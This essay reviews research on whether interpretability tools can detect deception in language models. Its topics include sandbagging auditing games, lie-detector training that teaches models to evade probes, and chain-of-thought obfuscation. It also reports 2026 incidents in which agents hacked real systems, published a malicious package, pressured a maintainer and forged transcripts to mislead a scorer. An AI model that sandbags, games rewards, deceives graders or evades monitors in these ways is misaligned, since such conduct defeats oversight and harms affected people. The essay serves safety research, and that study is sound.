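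Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right guess, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On a model that cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's investigations, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those. The benchmark measures a reader together with the agent using it, so a low score may reflect a weakness in either. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may need less help.

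On the hardest models, trained with example conversations and KTO, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat, and none raised success by more than 2.1 points. Prompting also lost most of its lead on these models.

### When people work against the detector

In those audits, the experimenters fixed the targets, and no opposing team tried to beat the auditor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added one. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged. Those two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

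The red team was allowed to mislead. It trained sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. It also gave models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract false accusations.

After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and activation probes, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. The probes did better than the prompting methods, signalling deception in a sandbagger on many different tests. But they also raised false alarms over the double negatives, and the blue team found their scores hard to interpret and trust. By making innocent models look guilty, the red team stopped the blue team from relying on the probes' signal without having to remove it from the sandbagger's activations.

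The blue team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But it sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the team ended with two of five right, still worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train a model on examples from the test before measuring its abilities.

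One blue team and a handful of models can't give a reliable failure rate, but the result is very different from Anthropic's experience with models that made no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of two harmless ones. Sabotage may be easier to spot than underperformance, so concealment may not explain the whole difference.

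### What the models were hiding from

A model could keep these secrets without any information about its reader or any goal of defeating it. Cywiński and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal secrets in words, but did not reward activations that were harder to read. When a reader fails on such a model, it fails even though the model isn't resisting, and any success may not carry over to a model that does resist. The sandbagging game did have an opponent, but it was the team of people who could choose the training data and the tests, rather than the models they trained.

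Implanting a secret can also make it unusually easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets, and methods that read internals did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. They fixed this by adding ten unrelated examples for every secret one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their 56 models, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and interpretable part of what a model represents. A motive that developed gradually over a long training run might be more spread out.

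But artificial training can also make the auditor's job harder. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about sandbagging in writing that an auditor could read. A model that came to sandbag by itself might have to think it through first. However, it might also adapt when people tried to restore its abilities, which the password-locked models did not.

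The success of prompting also depends on these particular models. Many of the attacks work because the model keeps its secret only when it writes as the assistant, which makes sense if training taught it to deny the secret in the assistant's replies. The attacks would have less to exploit if a model pursued its goal in every role, but none of these experiments tested such a model. Prompting matches or beats reading here, but that is weak evidence about which would do better against a real adversary.

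### Why real deception is hard to label

A better test would use a model that deceives people for its own ends, with each statement correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have such examples and will struggle to get them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Labelling a statement as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to do.

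Smith and colleagues compare kinds of deception in animals and people. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about what its owner will believe. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about the opponent's beliefs, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice looks more like the dog, as do Mallen and colleagues' quirky models. Smith and colleagues say the same of an earlier set of password-locked models from the UK institute. A detector that works on learned reflexes might miss deliberate deception if the two have little in common inside the model.

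Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one existing test, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in this test, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. It is at least unclear whether Gemini meant to deceive anybody. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario on which the Apollo probe did so well, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

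A prompt may also change what a model believes. Gemini kept insisting under ordinary questioning that it was Qwen, a different company's model, after being told that it was. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini has accepted the new identity, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, and a researcher who labels it a lie will mark a detector wrong for correctly classifying it as honest.

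Each of the obvious responses helps a little. Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false and ignore its motives, as many lie-detection studies do, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could take labels from cases where a model writes out its intention to deceive, but a detector might then learn to recognise that kind of writing and fail on a model that plans silently. They could also study models carrying out tasks, where a model's actions may contradict what it says. Smith and colleagues see promise in this, but think most such cases will have simpler explanations than strategic deception, and that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

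Researchers also hoped to use models fine-tuned to keep a secret, but training a model never to reveal a belief removes the easiest way of showing that it holds one. Cywiński and colleagues instead test whether the secret affects other behaviour, such as the gender model's advice, an approach Smith and colleagues consider promising. This test shows what the model knows, but not that it intends to mislead anyone.

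Testing censored models addresses part of the objection, because their falsehoods weren't created for an experiment and the correct facts are available. It is still just as hard to tell whether the models are deceiving anyone strategically, since developers trained their responses to certain subjects, which could easily have made those responses automatic.

A detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could currently demonstrate it, and that people will want a demonstration before they halt a model's release because a detector flagged it. They add that good labels wouldn't guarantee a good detector, since deception may have no common mechanism inside a model. For example, a chess program can repeatedly make the same type of attack because its search keeps finding it, without any part of the program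 representing that type of attack.

The SmartVault's owners could avoid some of this because they want to know about the diamond, not the model's intentions. They can label easy scenes without deciding what counts as a lie. But they would need to test the reporter on an adversarial predictor to find out whether it would work on one.

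## What happens when a reader's verdict is used to train the model?

Developers who can detect deception in a model's activations may want to train it away by penalising the model whenever the reader flags deception. This can make the model harder to read even if it has no goals and no information about the reader. *The Story So Far* (2026), an introduction to interpretability on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a hypothetical example in which developers want a model to ignore race in hiring decisions, so they penalise activations in the direction a probe associates with race. If thinking about race also helps the model predict text, training may move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't cover. The essay compares this unintentional change to synaptic connections rearranging themselves.

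### Two ways to lower the penalty

Suppose training rewards

r − λd

where r is the reward for the task, d is the detector's score and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty shrinks if the model stops behaving in the way the detector looks for. It also shrinks if the behaviour continues and the detector stops responding to it. The formula treats these outcomes alike because it contains the detector's score, not the behaviour itself.

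For example, suppose a lie earns 2 points on the task and the truth earns 1. The detector's score is 1 for a lie it catches and 0 for everything else, and λ is 3, so the truth is worth 1 point, a caught lie −1 and a missed lie 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model lies at random, the average lie earns 2 − 3t points, which beats the truth only when t is below one third. But if training can lead the model to lies that the detector misses, each of them earns 2 points, no matter how many other lies the detector would catch. A larger λ doesn't help, because a missed lie incurs no penalty.

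The outcome therefore depends partly on how much the unwanted behaviour adds to the task reward. If a lie earned no more than the truth, an undetected lie would bring no advantage. The outcome also depends on how easily training can reach a version of the behaviour that the detector misses. When developers make the detector's score part of the loss, training can calculate how to adjust each weight to lower that score. When they instead add the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an evasive output by chance before training can reinforce it.

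Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, describes training on a detector's verdict as following the path of least resistance. The detector has to be very robust if the model can do well on its task only by defeating it. When an honest solution does almost as well, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning that solution.

For a pure predictor, this comparison can favour evasion. Suppose developers of the SmartVault's predictor penalised a probe's score for "robber". If training removed the information, the forecasts would get worse. Training could instead move the information into a form the probe couldn't read, which would eliminate the penalty and keep the forecasts just as good. porby's argument in the *FAQ* therefore holds only if training never acts directly on the model's internals.

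### Preference learning with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training produces honest models and when it produces models that lie undetected. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has background information, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

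Cundy and Gleave assumed that developers can afford careful labellers for only 5% of the examples. They used those examples to train a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For the rest, they simulated cheaper labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the probe flags it. As in the example above, the rewards were 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. The simulated labellers therefore chose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

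Cundy and Gleave then compared two ways of training on these labels. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of ready-made answers and never writes its own. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. GRPO therefore lets the model explore. Three of the trained models show how much the results varied:

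| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the trained models' answers once the probe caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. A model that lied at random would have gained from lying only if the probe caught fewer than a third of lies, so these models had evidently learned to tell lies that the probe missed. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the probe got worse but stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy. A model trained with DPO can learn that the labels often favour lies, but with only one pair of answers per question, it has little chance to learn which lies the probe misses.

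Deception also depended on how close the model stayed to the original. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which in this case was fairly honest to begin with. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies.

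Developers may be tempted to use a less sensitive probe because false alarms cost money. In these experiments, raising the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91% meant flagging 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%. The extra false alarms would be worth accepting to avoid a model that lies most of the time, but developers would have to know that their probe was catching so few lies that they risked this outcome. They couldn't know this for latent knowledge, because measuring the share of lies a reader catches requires labelled lies.

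The probe always read the activations of the original Llama as it processed an answer, not those of the model in training. The GRPO models therefore evaded it by changing what they wrote, not how they represented a lie. Many of their lies still scored well above truthful answers while staying under the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

It is unclear how these results would change with more capable models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They expect probes to become more accurate as models grow, but also expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples of missed lies. A reward model with access to the true rewards generally led to more deception at the same probe accuracy. They recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping the trained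 model close to an honest one, and checking for evasion with a second detector that is not used in training.

### Rewarding corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to state fewer falsehoods (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). One probe locates the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. When that estimate is high, Gemma must keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is these scores multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check claims.

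The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processes the trained model's text. The copy's weights never change, so it always computes the same activations for the same text. Training can therefore raise the reward only by changing the text the trained model writes, not by rearranging that model's activations.

Cundy and Gleave's probe had the same protection, and their GRPO models still learned to evade it. The incentives are probably the more important difference. Their labels gave a lie the probe missed twice the reward of the truth, whereas nothing in Gemma's reward favoured false claims for their own sake. Gemma could still have learned to write bad corrections that the probes scored highly, but Prasad and colleagues found that good ones were easier for it to learn.

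With the full system, Gemma's answers contained 58% fewer false claims. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which seemed to make it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections made roughly 31% fewer false claims, which means that much of the benefit didn't depend on the training. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just learned to make fewer claims.

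Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. For each false claim, they generated 32 responses from the trained model and used the reward probes to select the best. The selected responses were about equally good whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model, although this comparison used a single training run. The probe for false claims, which the training never rewarded or penalised, flagged 56–61% of the false claims, and 85–88% of the claims it flagged were false. It scored an AUROC of 0.94 in earlier tests, but in those tests Gemini had already located the claims, so the figures don't show whether training made the probe worse.

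The main weakness of this evidence is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. If the probes learned Gemini's mistakes, the grades wouldn't reveal it, though Prasad and colleagues also checked many cases by hand. They acknowledge that Gemma might learn to evade the probes with more training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that the method has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

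### Should readers stay out of training?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the technique they use to find out how the model produced it. Otherwise, they teach the model to defeat the technique and can no longer see the model's reasoning where they most need to.

Suppose one in ten of the models that a company trains would deceive its users, and a reader catches 90% of those without raising false alarms. If the company uses the reader only to discard finished models, about 1.1% of the models that pass will be deceptive. If it also trains models to pass, that share could be lower or much higher. The reader's approval no longer helps to tell which, because training has selected for it, so the company would need another reader to find out.

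Nanda doesn't dispute that this could happen, but argues that nobody has shown how often it does. All training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Internals may also contain information that behaviour lacks, since a model that behaves well for the right reasons can produce the same text as one that behaves well because it suspects a test. Prasad and colleagues' results give some support for this. When choosing among 256 possible corrections, their probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings.

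A commenter on Nanda's essay argues that developers can now trace bad behaviour from the output back to the written reasoning and then to the activations. If they also train on the activations, they may have no earlier stage to examine. The same commenter worries that companies will adopt any technique that seems to work unless somebody proves it harmful. Another commenter points out that reward models with a linear final step are already much like probes on a model's last layer, and that training on them doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability.

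The outcome may depend largely on whether developers update the reader during training. If they keep a probe fixed, Nanda expects they could probably fit a new one to the finished model. If they refit it every 100 steps, the model is trained against each new version, and might end up unreadable by any simple probe. But refitting would probably also make training better at changing behaviour, so developers have a reason to do it.

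*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) considers the obvious version of this training almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but suggests that a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as the essay claims the brain does, could avoid the problem. A reader would inspect the beliefs, and its output would affect the reward, but the reward would update only the desires, so training would have no direct way to make the beliefs harder to read. An evasive plan could still arise by chance and earn a reward, and the system would then repeat it.

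Keeping the reader out of training may not fully protect it either. The evidence comes from work on monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI found in 2025 that training against a monitor of this reasoning can teach a model to misbehave without writing anything the monitor detects. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can happen even when the monitor checks only the final answer. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Training can also reinforce safe-looking reasoning because it tends to lead to answers that score well. Nobody has shown whether activations become harder to read in the same way.

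Companies also have to keep the reader's output out of training in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice". Yet according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the oversight signal used in training. One error went unnoticed for a long time.

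Goodfire proposes training with some readers and testing with others. Probes and sparse autoencoders, which need little compute, would guide the training, and slower tools such as activation oracles would examine the finished model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) favours the same split between training and evaluation. This works only if defeating one set of readers leaves the other set working, and Goodfire acknowledges that its tools may share assumptions about how models store information. Goodfire has more hope for activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships than a probe can. Nanda lists it as an open question whether training against a probe would also break activation oracles.

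## Are today's leading models closer to the goal-agnostic or the adversarial case?

Today's leading models are first trained to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn them into assistants, and into agents that carry out long tasks. porby's argument that a model has no motive to disguise its activations applies to the text predictor, but the later training may have added goals that disguising activations would help achieve. There is good evidence that leading models sometimes mislead people in what they write, but researchers who have read these models' activations have not reported any model disguising them.

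### What survives of porby's view

porby's *FAQ* dates from 2023, when the fine-tuned models people knew best were ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Claude 2. porby suspected that they departed slightly from the goal-agnostic ideal, though too little to matter for their use. A pretrained predictor plays a helpful assistant only if the prompt calls for one. Fine-tuning makes the assistant the default, so the character's values may operate without anything in the prompt to switch them on. porby expected this to change the assistant's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but thought the changes would look more like noise than a consistent shift.

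Heavy reinforcement learning for a distant result worried porby more, because it lets a model learn goals that nobody chose. A network trained this way from scratch usually fails because it hardly ever reaches the reward, but a capable language model can reach it often enough to learn. porby didn't know how far developers could take this training, but guessed that a model would become useless before it became dangerous.

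Recent evidence contradicts that guess. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, engaged in reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts on three common benchmarks for agents. Reward hacking means satisfying the test or reward without doing the intended task. Goodfire counts a wide range of behaviour, including reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution against instructions, so this doesn't mean that the models were trying to deceive somebody half the time. But the behaviour is far too regular to be noise, and the models are useful despite it.

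porby's distinction between fixed and conditional preferences has held up better. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises, in which they had to retrieve a secret file from a fictional target, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of one incident and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A model with a fixed desire to break into computers wouldn't care about permission.

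Yet bad behaviour is much easier to trigger in these models than with porby's imagined switch, on which only one position in 10⁵⁰⁰ produces a devil. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found none as severe beyond the four it already knew about, which involved seven runs, or roughly one transcript in 70 million. But in security tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

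So the dangerous positions are rare among prompts overall but common among those that tell a capable model to hack something. The institute's testers found one without looking for it. porby's definition reserves its strictest condition for optimisers that resist correction. Mythos 5 is a poor example of porby's devil because it stopped in Anthropic's replays once the evidence that its target was real became unambiguous, though it had continued despite a lot of weaker evidence.

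### Suspicions that Claude didn't mention

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is some evidence that reinforcement learning has not pushed leading models towards the adversarial end. If it had, we might expect their unstated thoughts to have become hard to read.

In one of the audit's tests, Claude Opus was told that an engineer called Kyle was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, produced the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

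Nobody can look up what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed in situations where Opus's suspicion ought to change. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if even one description referred to a test. That threshold is low enough that a reader that wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of responses.

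The rule flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it was being tested. On a set of coding tasks that check whether Claude will do something destructive, such as deleting important files, Anthropic puts the share of flagged responses at 16%.

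Next, the researchers computed a pattern of activations associated with being tested and added it to Opus's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations, mentions of testing rose when they added the pattern and fell when they subtracted it. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had just inserted the idea of a test into the activations the reader was describing.

Rewriting the prompts avoids that problem. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same on all eleven rewritten evaluations, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

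The reader started as a copy of Opus, so it could still be recognising an exam question from traces of the text in the activation, even if Opus did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely because the reader sees one activation at a time and can't combine clues from the whole conversation. They also warn against treating the percentages as a measure of how strongly Opus believed anything.

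The most convincing corroboration comes from a case where the descriptions pointed to a fault that researchers could check for in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The descriptions suggested that Opus was fixated on the unstated idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they later found foreign-language examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

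The audit shows that a leading model can know something without saying it, and that this knowledge can still be read from its internals. It doesn't show that Opus was hiding anything. Nobody had asked Opus whether it thought it was being tested, and people also leave most of what they think unsaid.

### Misleading output, readable activations

A better test is a case where the model's output is misleading. In one such case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report the tool's results accurately. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out the sum and was relying on its own answer, and a separate method for tracing a model's computation supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception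 only at the token where Opus gave the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

Claude Mythos Preview went further during a training task whose instructions prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that a program expands into longer code. It used one anyway and put a line at the top of the script declaring that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them. Its written output mentioned neither the grader nor the intent to mislead.

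Individual claims in these descriptions are often wrong, so the motive is less certain than the false line, which is visible in the script. If the descriptions are right, Mythos Preview was deceiving the grader while remaining legible to another reader. That is very different from porby's ideal predictor, but it also isn't what one would expect from a model working against every possible reader.

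Goodfire found something similar with a much simpler reader. Its researchers used the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. They then searched for the internet texts that activated this direction most strongly. One describes computers designed to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a program for converting aerial photographs into maps, which cheated by using a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither text resembles the code examples, so the direction evidently represents something broader than a programming habit.

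According to Goodfire, probes built on this signal generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. The title's claim that models "know" they are hacking is slightly stronger than this evidence supports. A direction that responds to an article about someone else's cheating may represent cheating as a topic, and an agent could represent a test as easy to game without intending to game it. Still, training made these models frequent reward hackers and left a signal of the hacking that a linear probe can detect.

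A plausible reason is that a grader that rewards a finished task gives the same reward whether or not a probe could have followed the model's plan. Training may strengthen the cheating, but it creates no pressure to make the cheating unreadable. This changes if developers also train on a reader's verdict.

### Less of the thinking reaches the page

For several years, people have monitored AI agents mostly by reading the reasoning the agents write out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer expects this to be enough. The team has shifted its focus from a long-term attempt to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations.

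Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were also weakening in the institute's own tests.

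porby thought a language model was unlikely to contain a hidden subsystem with its own goal, partly because the model has little room for one between input and output, so training would probably trim anything that didn't help prediction. This reason is weaker if models can now do much more in that space without writing anything down.

It doesn't follow that the models have started to hide their reasoning. A model may solve a problem in a single step, as a person might multiply 17 by 24 in their head without meaning to conceal the working. A monitor that reads only text can't distinguish that model from one that deliberately keeps a plan out of its text, and activations may be the only place to tell them apart.

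### What internals added after the 2026 incidents

In the most serious of the four 2026 incidents that Anthropic assessed, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the add-on code for Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The model wrote throughout the incident that it was in a simulation.

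Anthropic at first accepted what Claude said about its beliefs, and later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. The original had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

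When researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answer, it was also more likely to admit that it might have done harm.

The activations added little to this. Anthropic says only that its analyses "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state or were more confident than it was. There was equally weak evidence that an unreleased research model, involved in another of the incidents, had rationalised continuing. In both cases, most of the evidence comes from the behavioural experiments.

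Even an honest reporter might not have settled the matter. If Mythos 5 represented the internet as real but wrote that it was simulated, the reporter would have exposed the difference. But if the bias had affected what the model represented, the reporter would have honestly answered "simulated" and been wrong.

The AISI incident raises the same difficulty. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing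 so would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other developers.

Their evidence comes from behaviour and written reasoning. It shows that a person could get the relevant knowledge by asking, at least some of the time, which suggests that it wasn't deeply buried. The evidence also suggests that a monitor reading the reasoning produced during the attack could be badly misled. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have let the PyPI attack pass because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

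### Agents that tried to edit their own record

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions in those four incidents, but agents in an incident at OpenAI did try to conceal evidence of theirs. In July 2026, while taking a cybersecurity benchmark, they broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, this was reconnaissance to find out how to get away with cheating on the evaluation.

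*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that the agents had done extensive research into forging, editing or deleting their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful forgery. The forgeries it found were all minor, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

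These agents meet most of the description of an adversarial model. They had a goal, believed a reader could stop them from achieving it, and tried to hide what they had done from that reader. The goal came from the benchmark and may have lasted only as long as the run, but even a temporary goal can motivate concealment.

We don't know what their activations looked like. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. The main model in the incident was a research model, and METR couldn't question it afterwards because, according to OpenAI, even OpenAI's own researchers no longer had access to it. The written record was still valuable. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

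Reading the activations would also have been difficult. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques work poorly on long, agentic behaviour of this kind. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, far too long for a language-model reader to describe every activation.

### Would the same motive reach the activations?

The models that forged transcripts were trying to deceive a reader they believed existed. A model that believed people were reading its activations, and that had as much to lose, would have the same reason to interfere with its activations. This is the best argument for taking the adversarial case seriously now, and it doesn't require a model with grand ambitions, since wanting to pass a test seems to be enough.

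Such a model could edit a transcript if it had access to files, but it would have no comparable tool for changing its own activations. In the neurofeedback experiments, most models couldn't shift a probe's score at all while their words stayed fixed, and the rest shifted it very slightly. Those were open models, so the leading models may be better at this.

On present evidence, then, leading models sit in different places depending on who is reading. Towards people and monitors that read their text, they are sometimes adversarial. Towards readers of their activations they have so far behaved much as porby would expect of a goal-agnostic model, even though they no longer fit porby's definition very well. There is also no sign of a steady slide in one direction. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the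 newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. (Both of the newer models first stated that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.)

The lack of reported cases of disguised activations is only modestly reassuring, because a successfully disguised activation would look like an ordinary one. But if the reader doesn't report a thought, that doesn't prove the model disguised it. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned one, and it obviously wasn't hiding a suspicion it had just put in writing. The sampled tokens may have missed the relevant passage, but descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion often didn't mention it either.

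To show that a model is really concealing something, researchers would need to find a fact that the model demonstrably acts on, that trained reporters could recover from an earlier version, and that newly trained reporters can't recover from the current one. They would also have to rule out a harmless change in how the model stores the fact. Only developers could run that comparison on leading models, because they hold the activations and the earlier versions.
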